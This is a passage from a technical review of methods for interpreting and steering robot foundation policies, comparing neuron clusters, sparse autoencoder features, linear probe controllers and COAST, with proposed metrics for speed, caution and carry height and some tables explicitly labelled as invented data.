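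Tcheng and Zhu also use a better measure of height than earlier work. If $z_t$ is the height at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the horizontal distance to the next position, then

$$h_{\text{carry}} = \frac{\sum_t d_t\, z_t}{\sum_t d_t},$$

summed over the steps in which the robot is carrying an object. Suppose the arm carries a bowl at 10 cm for ten steps and then hovers at 30 cm for 100 steps without moving sideways. The ordinary average height is 28 cm, but $h_{\text{carry}}$ is 10 cm. A robot can't score well on this measure just by getting stuck in a high position.

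### Slow, careful and stuck

Caution is the hardest concept to test because both caution and failure can look like slowness. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can merge "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They mention "careful" as a concept a cluster could represent, but report no results for such a cluster. Half the neurons in the "slow" cluster they tested are "safe" neurons, and they measured only how far the end-effector would move. No published experiment appears to have separated caution from slowness in a neuron cluster.

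The distinction matters because a careful robot slows down or changes course only where something could go wrong. *Act on What You See* (2026) trains a robot that moves among people to do this. If the robot's clearance over the next second stays above 0.3 m, it learns the normal path. Between 0.15 and 0.3 m, it learns an evasive path with movements scaled to 30%, and below 0.15 m it learns to stop. Static steering holds the neurons at the same value whether the nearest object is 2 cm or 50 cm away, so any difference in response must come from the rest of the network.

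Several measurements together could separate the three cases. The first is speed while moving, which can use the same weighting as carry height. If $d_t$ is now the distance moved in step $t$ and $v_t$ is the speed during that step,

$$v_{\text{move}} = \frac{\sum_t d_t\, v_t}{\sum_t d_t}.$$

Two arms that each travel 20 cm in ten seconds have the same average speed, 2 cm/s, but can differ in $v_{\text{move}}$. Suppose both receive ten commands per second. If one moves 0.2 cm in every step, its $v_{\text{move}}$ is also 2 cm/s. If the other moves 2 cm in each of the first ten steps and then stands still, its $v_{\text{move}}$ is 20 cm/s.

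Comparing this speed near objects with the speed in free space gives a measure of caution:

$$\rho = \frac{v_{\text{near}}}{v_{\text{free}}}.$$

"Near" could mean within 5 cm of anything except the object the robot is about to grasp, and "free" could mean more than 15 cm from everything. A cluster that only slows the arm leaves ρ roughly unchanged, while one that makes the arm more cautious lowers ρ.

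Clearance, the smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle, shows whether the robot keeps away from danger. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) uses a related measure for a policy's first predicted action in a hazardous scene. With $\mathbf{p}_0$ as the gripper's starting position, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{end}}$ as its position after the action and $\mathbf{q}$ as the location of the danger, the change in distance is

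$$\Delta d = \lVert \mathbf{p}_{\text{end}} - \mathbf{q} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{p}_0 - \mathbf{q} \rVert .$$

A positive value means the gripper moved away. Actions that produce no movement get a response score of zero, so a frozen arm gets no credit for avoiding the danger.

Contact force, measured by a wrist sensor or taken from the simulator, would show how hard the arm hits or presses on things. The measurement should leave out grip force, since a robot has to squeeze a cup to lift it.

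Detecting that a robot is stuck requires its movement history. For navigation, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) checks whether the robot is back within 1 cm of a position where an earlier step forward moved it less than 1 cm, and is facing about the same way. This detects a robot that is pushing against something. When OpenVLA gets stuck, it is often because the policy itself keeps choosing near-zero movements. Recording both the commanded and the actual movement would distinguish the two cases.

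These invented results show what each case might look like:

| Invented data | Unsteered | Slow | Slow and careful | Slow and stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed while moving, free space | 20 cm/s | 10 cm/s | 16 cm/s | 18 cm/s |
| Speed while moving, near objects | 10 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 3 cm/s | 9 cm/s |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Smallest clearance | 2 cm | 2 cm | 5 cm | 11 cm |
| Peak contact force | 12 N | 8 N | 3 N | 1 N |
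| Share of time standing still | 10% | 10% | 12% | 85% |
| Completion | 90% | 88% | 87% | 5% |

The stuck arm has the best clearance and the lowest contact force because it rarely gets near anything. A safety measure is therefore misleading without the completion rate. Looking only at successful runs can also mislead, because steering may leave only the easy cases. It would be better to compare pairs of steered and unsteered runs that start from the same position and both succeed, and to report the failures separately.

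With these measures, an experimenter could test the "slow" cluster's three "slow" neurons and three "safe" neurons separately on a cluttered table. If the "safe" neurons lower ρ and increase clearance while the "slow" neurons reduce speed everywhere, then π0-FAST represents caution separately from slowness, and the combined cluster needs a different name. If both groups have the same effect, the "safe" label adds nothing. If only one group has an effect, it would show that the UR5 result depends on those neurons.

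### Words for opposites

Some neurons in the published clusters promote a word together with its opposite. Two neurons in the "low" cluster also promote "high", and one in the "up" cluster promotes "Down". This happens because opposites appear in so many of the same contexts that training tends to give them similar output vectors. For example, both "high" and "low" are likely to follow "the shelf is too", so the model has to give both a good score.

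A simple model shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the output vectors share a part $s$ for the topic of height and differ in a part $p$ for the end of the scale:

$$w_{\text{high}} = s + p, \qquad w_{\text{low}} = s - p .$$

If $s$ and $p$ are at right angles and have lengths of 0.9 and 0.44, the two words have a cosine of 0.61, even though they mean the opposite. Now take two neurons. The value vector of the "topic" neuron is one unit along $s$ and 0.1 units along $p$. The value vector of the "direction" neuron is one unit along $p$. Holding each at 10 changes the scores as follows:

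| Neuron | "High" | "Low" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | +9.4 | +8.6 | 0.9 |
| Direction | +4.4 | −4.4 | 8.8 |

"High" is the top word for both neurons, so both could end up in a "high" cluster. A nearest-neighbour search wouldn't exclude the topic neuron either, because its semantic embedding is close to the average of the two words' embeddings and has a cosine of 0.91 with "high". But the topic neuron mostly represents height as a subject. Steering with it might make height matter more in the policy's next choice, and the arm could move up or down.

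The direction neuron pushes towards "high" when its activation is positive and towards "low" when it is negative, so the name "high" describes only half of what it can do.

Reading the bottom of the word list would help tell topic neurons from direction neurons, because "low" is near the top of a topic neuron's list and near the bottom of a direction neuron's. A better selection rule would rank neurons by the difference between their scores for "high" and "low", $(w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}}) \cdot v_i$, which cancels the shared topic. Topic neurons may be one reason an "up" cluster raises the arm slightly on one task and lowers it on others.

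*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* offers some indirect evidence that robot policies represent opposites close together. The researchers swapped direction words in LIBERO instructions, such as "left" for "right", in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In GR00T, these swaps were among the changes that most affected the predicted actions, but they barely altered a measure of how the network's internal states are arranged. The researchers suggest that direction words occupy a small region of the embedding space, so a small internal difference has a large effect on the action. They did not see this pattern clearly in π0.5.

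However, they didn't measure the distance between the words, and their result has another possible explanation. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs the network represents as similar to each other, before and after the change. Swapping every "left" and "right" could flip the whole arrangement, leaving the similarities the same however far apart the two words are. Calculating the cosine between the words' vectors would show directly how close they are.

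### Labels that drift

Häon and colleagues report that the meaning of value vectors can shift across models, tasks and time, and that a vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another. They give no measurements of this shift, so it's hard to tell how large it is or what causes it.

Individual neurons can't be matched between unrelated models. Neuron 242,252 in π0-FAST has no counterpart in OpenVLA, which comes from a different language model. Only the procedure for finding "slow" neurons can transfer, so a success in one model is weak evidence about the particular neurons found in the other.

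When developers fine-tune a model, its neurons keep their positions, so each neuron can be compared before and after. But a neuron's effect can change for three reasons. Its value vector may point in a new direction, which would show up in its word list. The later layers may respond differently to the same vector, which would not show up in the word list. The new task may also produce scenes in which the neuron has a different effect, even if the network is the same.

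The change in later layers is the most troublesome for labels because it can alter a neuron's effect without altering its word list. Suppose one unit of a neuron's value vector shortens the next movement by 2 mm in a general policy, but by only 0.1 mm after fine-tuning. If the value vector and the output matrix haven't changed, the neuron still has the same "slow" word list. So the earlier finding that common instruction words became only slightly more frequent in π0-FAST's word lists after fine-tuning doesn't show that steering with those neurons would still work.

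In the UR5 experiments, Häon and colleagues tested the "slow" neurons only in the model for the seal task. Overriding the same neurons in the model for the penguin task, which started from the same policy, would be an easy way to test whether the name still fits when the task and training data change. The researchers also don't say whether the word lists came from the general policy or from the fine-tuned models, which matters if fine-tuning changed the value vectors.

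### Testing a name

A good test would measure every cluster against every behaviour, including the behaviours it isn't named after. For "slow", it could work like this:

1. Choose clusters for "slow", "fast", "safe", "low" and "high", plus a synonym cluster for "gentle" and "gradual" that shares no neurons with "slow".
2. Draw 500 random sets of the same size from the same layers.
3. Adjust each set's strength until all sets change the policy's output by the same amount.
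4. Run every set on the same 200 recorded scenes and measure the next movement.
5. Use the named clusters and a few random sets to control the robot for whole tasks, and record the completion rate.
6. Repeat the test with the same neurons on new tasks and in another fine-tuned version of the model.

Random neurons tend to give a weaker push at the same α, and matching the strengths corrects for this. Liu and Deng compared removing a feature that had a coherent word list with removing one that didn't but wrote a vector of the same length, in the same layer and at the same position. Removing the feature with the coherent list had the larger effect on the score of the word in question in 88 to 100% of pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead adjusted each feature's strength until the model's output probabilities had shifted by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence.

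For a robot, matching the effect on the action tokens seems better than matching vector length, because two vectors of the same length can disturb the later layers by very different amounts. But if a random set needs an extreme strength to match the "slow" cluster, that strength is worth reporting too, since it may already be breaking the policy.

More comparisons require more random sets. Six clusters and three measurements of movement give 18 results. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a result should count only if it is more extreme than about 99.7% of random sets, which requires at least 359 sets. Running 500 sets on 200 scenes would take OpenVLA about five and a half hours, plus the time to match the strengths.

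The results might look like this, with invented figures. The movement columns show the change from the unsteered policy, measured in standard deviations of the random sets' results. A value beyond about 3 would be unusual for random neurons.

| Invented data | Step length | Height | ρ (near objects against free space) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow" | −5.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2 points |
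| "Gentle", "gradual" | −3.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −3 points |
| "Fast" | +3.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −4 points |
| "Safe" | −0.7 | +0.5 | −4.8 | −1 point |
| "Low" | −0.6 | −4.4 | +0.3 | −5 points |
| "High" | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.1 | −6 points |

In this example, the name "slow" matches what the cluster does on these tasks. The cluster shortens movements and hardly changes their height, its opposite lengthens movements, and different neurons with a similar meaning also shorten them. The "safe" cluster may make the arm more cautious, since it slows the arm mainly near objects, but confirming this would require measuring clearance and contact force.

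The name "low" is not justified, even though the cluster lowers the arm far more than random neurons do. The "high" cluster lowers the arm almost as much, so the two probably share an effect unrelated to whether their words mean low or high. Comparing "low" only with random neurons would not have revealed this.

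## Sparse features and learned directions as alternatives to neuron clusters

Steering a neuron cluster can change a network's activations only along the directions its neurons write to, and those directions often mix concepts. Several other methods learn directions from recordings of a policy's activations, so the directions don't have to match those of single neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds its units

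A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $h$, usually the residual stream at one layer and position, as a sum of a few features. In its common "TopK" form,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e (h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j .$$

The matrix $W_e$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$ that is the same for every input, and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts $W_e$, the directions and $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) calls the set of directions a dictionary.

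The sum resembles the feedforward layer's, with $z_j$ in place of a neuron's activation and $d_j$ in place of its value vector. But the autoencoder can learn any directions that let it represent each activation with few features. Suppose one neuron writes 0.8 parts "slow" and 0.6 parts "left", and another writes 0.8 parts "slow" and −0.6 parts "left". If the recordings include slow movements that don't go left and leftward movements that aren't slow, the autoencoder can learn one feature for "slow" and one for "left", although no neuron writes either direction alone. If every slow movement in the recordings also goes left in the same proportion, a single mixed feature describes the data just as well.

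Some robot studies, including *Beyond Task Success* (2026), first scale each activation to the same length, so that the features describe its direction rather than its size. Training does not label the features, so a researcher has to look at when each one is active to work out what it represents, and then change it while the model runs to find out whether the policy uses it.

### Features for stages of a task

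Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained autoencoders on eight layers of π0.5 (four in PaliGemma and four in the action expert) and several layers of OpenVLA. Each PaliGemma autoencoder had 2,048 features, up to 100 of which could be active at once. They checked by hand 120 features drawn at random from six of the autoencoders and found that the activity of 95 (79%) coincided with a recognisable event or visual state.

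Most features, however, were tied to particular recordings. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features as general or memorised and trained a simple classifier on four statistics: how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how strong it gets, and how long it stays on. In PaliGemma's layer 5, the classifier classified 32 of 2,044 features as general when π0.5 was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 104 of 2,046 when it was fine-tuned on the more varied DROID recordings. In OpenVLA's layer 8, it classified 8 of 1,775 as general.

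These counts support Häon and colleagues' concern that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training set, but they don't establish how much the policy itself has memorised. An autoencoder trained on a few scenes may well develop features specific to those scenes, even if the policy represents them in a general way. Training the autoencoder on activations from scenes outside the policy's training data would help distinguish memorisation by the policy from an effect of the autoencoder's training set. The OpenVLA count is less certain because the classifier was trained on π0.5 features.

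Swann and colleagues steered the policy by adding a multiple of one feature's direction at every token position. They tried two general features from π0.5 on three LIBERO tasks each. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Steering with it made the robot approach the object and hover there without picking it up. The other is normally active while the robot carries an object. Steering with it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and on one task the robot pushed the basket aside when it got there. The main results describe this behaviour but don't give success rates.

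Either feature would be hard to find with vocabulary projection, since no common word means "above the object and about to grasp". However, none of the eight general features that Swann and colleagues describe in detail represents speed.

### Features chosen by changes in movement

Jin and colleagues select features automatically, using the robot's movements instead of a keyword:

1. Record the path of the end-effector and find the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the whole path. These points tend to mark events such as a grasp or a release.
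2. Group similar events within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the task.
3. Score every feature by whether its activity spikes, steps up or steps down around these events.
4. Set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and measure task success.

The autoencoders were trained on 50 runs of each LIBERO task. In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the five best features lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while removing a random feature left it at 68.7%. When features were chosen for high activity rather than for changing at events, removal lowered success only to about 64%.

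In π0.5, removing a single feature from PaliGemma lowered the success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, while removing a high-scoring feature from the action expert usually reduced it to almost zero, whichever scoring rule had selected the feature. The policy therefore relies heavily on these action-expert features, but the test doesn't show that they represent particular events.

For control, changing the size of a movement is more useful than stopping it. One randomly chosen feature made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher. Another feature, selected by the scoring, raised the lift on a different task by 7.2 cm when amplified by 50%, and all 20 attempts succeeded. Finding these features took trial and error, and neither had a label that predicted its effect.

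The strength of an intervention is also hard to set. When Jin and colleagues gradually weakened action-expert features on LIBERO-10 (another name for LIBERO-Long), success fell from near normal to near zero over a narrow range of strengths, so they restricted that range on a real ALOHA arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. Suppressing a feature in the expert's last layer moved the gripper further from the requested chips, but they could not reliably choose which colour it approached.

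### Features with several dimensions

An ordinary autoencoder feature has one direction and one strength, which suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree. But a gripper's position takes three numbers to describe, so an autoencoder may need many features to represent it, each active in a small region.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each direction with a small block of directions:

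$$\hat h = \sum_g z_g D_g .$$

Here $z_g$ is a short list of numbers, usually three, and $D_g$ is a matrix with one direction for each number. The model switches each block on or off as a whole. The length of $z_g$ gives the feature's strength, and the direction of $z_g$ gives the feature's value, such as a particular position. With blocks of size one, the method becomes an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the study could train both on the same data in the same way. The data were about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes, with every image, text and state token kept separate.

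The most practical test asked a robot to put one object in a basket while the researchers changed features at the noun in the instruction, so that the policy would go for a different object. Each method had 60 trials:

| Features | Went for the other object | Put it in the basket | Average number of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 88.3% | 75.0% | 2.5 |
| Three-dimensional blocks | 100% | 93.3% | 2.3 |

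The difference in completed tasks is nearly three standard errors if the trials are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The feature counts are less informative because each block has three numbers. The researchers therefore have about seven numbers to set with 2.3 blocks, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary autoencoder.

The blocks did not have this advantage when the researchers edited image tokens and checked only the predicted movement. On new scenes, the ordinary features reproduced 97.3% of the desired change and the blocks 84.6%. At the last stage, which encoded the target's position, one feature of either kind was enough.

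The study tested how well a single feature or a single block could predict ten quantities, including the end-effector's position and displacement. Displacement is related to speed, but the study did not isolate speed itself. Blocks predicted better on average, partly because a prediction from one block uses three numbers instead of one. The features described in detail represent objects, containers, gripper opening, position and camera angle.

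The same paper also uses a feature to retrain a policy. One block in π0.5 was active after failed grasps. The researchers excluded the moments in DROID where it was active from the training signal, which removed 1.38% of the tokens. They then closed the robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp an object and timed how long it took to reopen. The paper's table gives 3.1 seconds for the ordinary policy and 12.9 for the retrained one, while its text gives 1.9 and 14.3. The retrained policy still completed all 20 undisturbed trials. A keyword search provides no comparable link to the training data because it doesn't use recordings.

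### Replacing an activation and steering it

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% when the activation $h$ at any single layer except the last was replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$. This test involved no steering, so the result measures how badly OpenVLA copes with reconstruction errors. It doesn't contradict the neuron experiments, which steered OpenVLA without stopping it from completing tasks.

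A neuron override only adds a vector to the residual stream. An autoencoder can work in the same way:

$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S} (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j ,$$

where $S$ is the set of features to change and $z'_j$ is the new strength. If no strength changes, $h'$ equals $h$, however poor the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues tried both kinds of intervention on OpenVLA, whose layers they number from 0 to 31:

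| Intervention | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| Replace the activation at layer 0, 16 or 24 | 0.0–0.2% |
| Replace the activation at layer 31 | 34.8% |
| Remove one random feature at layer 31, keep everything else | 68.7% |

The two findings are therefore compatible. OpenVLA can tolerate moderate neuron steering and, at least in the last layer, a small edit based on autoencoder features, but not the loss of whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

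*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports similar evidence from OpenVLA-OFT. Replacing activations with the reconstruction of their average over token positions reduced the success rate to 7.3%. Adding the change to the original activation instead prevented this collapse.

Continuous outputs still help a great deal, but the 99.2% figure is better than their average result. In the same paper's later comparison across all 32 layers and four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80.1% of runs when the autoencoder reconstructed each token separately, compared with 95.4% without the autoencoder.

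The 256 bins also may not be the only cause. OpenVLA generates its tokens one after another, so one wrong token can affect the rest of the command, whereas OpenVLA-OFT produces eight commands in one pass. Running an autoencoder through Tcheng and Zhu's version of OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps action tokens, would help separate these causes.

Reconstruction scores would not have revealed the problem. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet no run succeeded. The usual training objective treats an error in any direction as equally serious, while the policy may be sensitive to only some directions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tests a different cost for an error $e$:

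$$\text{cost}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e \cdot g_n)^2 ,$$

where $g_n$ describes how the probability of the correct action in example $n$ changes when the activation changes slightly. An error at right angles to every $g_n$ costs nothing. Training with this cost explained less of the variance but changed the probability of the recorded actions less.

### What it means when removing a feature has no effect

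*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also tested features by removing them. The researchers looked for features associated with concepts such as "put", "open" or "bowl", set one at a time to zero, and compared task success with and without it. They kept the rest of the activation, so reconstruction errors could not spoil the result. In OpenVLA-OFT, 92% of the combinations of concept and task showed no effect:

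| Model | Combinations with no effect | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | 95.4% |
| X-VLA | 82% | 95.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 54% | 89.9% |
| SmolVLA | 28% | 67.3% |

The paper attributes this to the models storing a concept redundantly in several features, so the others can take over when one is missing. That may be true, but the order of the models almost matches their order by success rate without intervention, and the results of a model that nearly always succeeds vary less by chance than those of an unreliable one. If a feature does nothing, two sets of five independent runs have the same number of successes about 64% of the time when the success rate is 95%, but only 26% of the time when it is 67%. If "no effect" means exactly the same number of successes, chance variation alone could explain part of the gap between OpenVLA-OFT and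 SmolVLA.

In the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, removing a feature caused a drop of at least 50 percentage points in 40% or more of the combinations at most layers. In the other three models, drops this large occurred in fewer than 10% of the combinations at almost every layer. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain how often they occurred in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

These results don't show that a "slow" cluster would fail in OpenVLA-OFT, because the tests removed features and measured success, whereas Häon and colleagues strengthened neurons and measured movement. Removing a feature that slows the arm would count as having no effect if the robot could finish the task without it. In the bowl experiments, for example, the robot lifted the bowl several centimetres higher and still succeeded every time.

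Steering could succeed even if features were redundant. If five features could each supply a signal that the policy needs, removing one would leave four others to supply it. Strongly amplifying that same feature could still change what the policy does. Adding a signal can also harm a model that tolerates removals, as happened with Tcheng and Zhu's "up" cluster in their version of OpenVLA-OFT.

### Linear observers and controllers

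An autoencoder finds features first and leaves the naming for later. Buurmeijer and colleagues start with a known quantity, such as one component of the robot's next movement, and look for a direction that predicts it. Their observer is a linear probe,

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + c ,$$

with $w$ and $c$ fitted to recorded activations for which the researchers know the true value of $y$. The controller then changes the activation just enough to bring the estimate to a target $y^*$. The shortest vector that does this is

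$$\delta = \frac{y^* - \hat y}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $c = 0$ and $h = (1, 1)$, the estimate is 7 mm. For a target of 5 mm, the controller adds δ = (−0.24, −0.32), and the new activation (0.76, 0.68) gives an estimate of exactly 5 mm. Unlike static steering of a neuron cluster, the controller has a target, so it would add nothing if the estimate were already 5 mm.

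This could also solve the problem that a fixed push lengthens some movements and shortens others. Suppose three probes estimate a planned movement of (6, 0, −8) mm, which is 10 mm long. A controller could set the targets to half of each estimate, giving (3, 0, −4) mm, or 5 mm in the same direction. It would recalculate the targets at each step, so it would slow the arm in whatever direction it was moving. This depends on the probes being accurate and on the later layers producing movements that match the new targets.

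The second condition matters because a probe can find information that the policy never uses. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* provides some evidence that policies do use what probes find. Its linear probes predicted components of the action with an $R^2$ of 97 to 98%, and the policy failed when the researchers removed the probes' directions from its activations. The paper also notes that Buurmeijer and colleagues used their controller on a real DROID robot to change how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose.

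Buurmeijer and colleagues found action features much easier to separate in π0.5 than in OpenVLA, so linear control may suit OpenVLA less well. But Swann and colleagues cite a study in which linear probes read object positions and actions from OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy at most layers. The studies may have measured different things, and it is easier to classify a scene into one of a few states than to estimate the size of a movement.

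### Steering towards successful runs

COAST (Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering) learns from a few successful and failed runs and steers one layer's activations towards a subspace associated with success. A subspace is a set of directions, so the method doesn't need to find a single direction for "success".

A conceptor, the mathematical tool behind the name, works as an adjustable filter. If $R$ is the average of $h h^\top$ over a set of activations and γ is a setting chosen by the researcher, the standard definition is

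$$C = R\,\big(R + \gamma^{-2} I\big)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by $C$ mostly preserves the directions in which the recorded activations were large and shrinks the others. With γ = 1, a direction with an average square of 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with an average square of 0.1 keeps about 9%.

According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, COAST raised success on the instructed task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, and its tests included a DROID robot. Because π0-FAST outputs action tokens, its result is further evidence that such models can tolerate changes to their activations. But the method doesn't let an operator ask for a slower or higher movement. COAST might slow the robot down or speed it up, depending on whether slow or fast runs succeed more often.

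### The methods compared

| | Data needed | Source of the label | Architectures tested | What an operator can control | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron clusters | weights and a few words, no recordings | words that the neurons promote | mostly token output (OpenVLA, π0-FAST), also X-VLA and DualVLN | a concept, with one strength and an uncertain effect | small at low strengths in some tests, a third of runs lost in another, most runs lost at 20 |
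| Sparse autoencoder features | 500,000 to 52 million activations in the larger studies | a person or recorded events, after training | π0.5, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 | a stage of the task, an object or lift height, once someone finds the right feature | from almost none to total failure, depending on the feature and layer |
| Multi-dimensional features | about 52 million activations | a person or robot measurements, after training | mainly MolmoAct2 and π0.5 | which object the robot takes and where it reaches | 93.3% of redirected tasks completed |
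| Linear observers and controllers | activations paired with measured values | the measured quantity, chosen beforehand | π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, with weak separation in OpenVLA | a numerical target for part of a movement | kept low by making the smallest sufficient change |
| COAST | a few successes and failures per task | the outcome of each run | π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.5 | success on the task, not a chosen property of the movement | increased |

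As the second column shows, the main advantage of neuron clusters is that every other method requires running the policy first. Häon and colleagues chose clusters for this reason. Linear probes need the least extra work when recordings already exist, because a robot's log contains its positions and commands.

The numbers in the last column come from different models and tasks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Redirecting a robot to another object is also a different problem from making it move more slowly. A few studies compare two methods directly.

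*Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares autoencoder features with a plain direction. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with filler text and tried to restore the goal by editing layer 5 of PaliGemma. The plain direction was the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. The policy succeeded in 74 of 150 runs with this direction, and in 64 with a direction built from 32 autoencoder features. The difference is only slightly more than one standard error, so the autoencoder gave no clear benefit here, although its features may be easier to interpret.

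Tcheng and Zhu compared a neuron cluster with a learned change to the model's weights. The learned change raised the arm where the "up" cluster did not. Training it requires a way to measure the desired behaviour, but height is easy to measure.

The closest comparison between neurons and autoencoder features comes from Jin and colleagues, who reproduced the value-vector projection of Häon and colleagues as a baseline for their real-robot study of π0.5. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that they could not steer the policy semantically through the feedforward neurons. π0.5 doesn't express its commands in the language model's vocabulary, so it is a harder case for neuron clusters than OpenVLA or π0-FAST. The result also doesn't show that autoencoder features would have succeeded, since they didn't reliably control the choice of colour either.

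No published test of speed control appears to compare a "slow" cluster with an autoencoder feature or a linear controller in the same model. The best evidence for controlling speed with a learned method is still Khayatan and colleagues' work on π0.5 and SmolVLA, neither of which Häon and colleagues used.

π0-FAST would be a good place for such a test, because neuron clusters, linear pushes and COAST have all had some effect there. The UR5 recordings could supply the labels for a linear probe and help to identify a speed feature in an autoencoder trained on a larger set. The experimenter could adjust each method until the arm moved 20% more slowly, then compare completion rates and changes in height.
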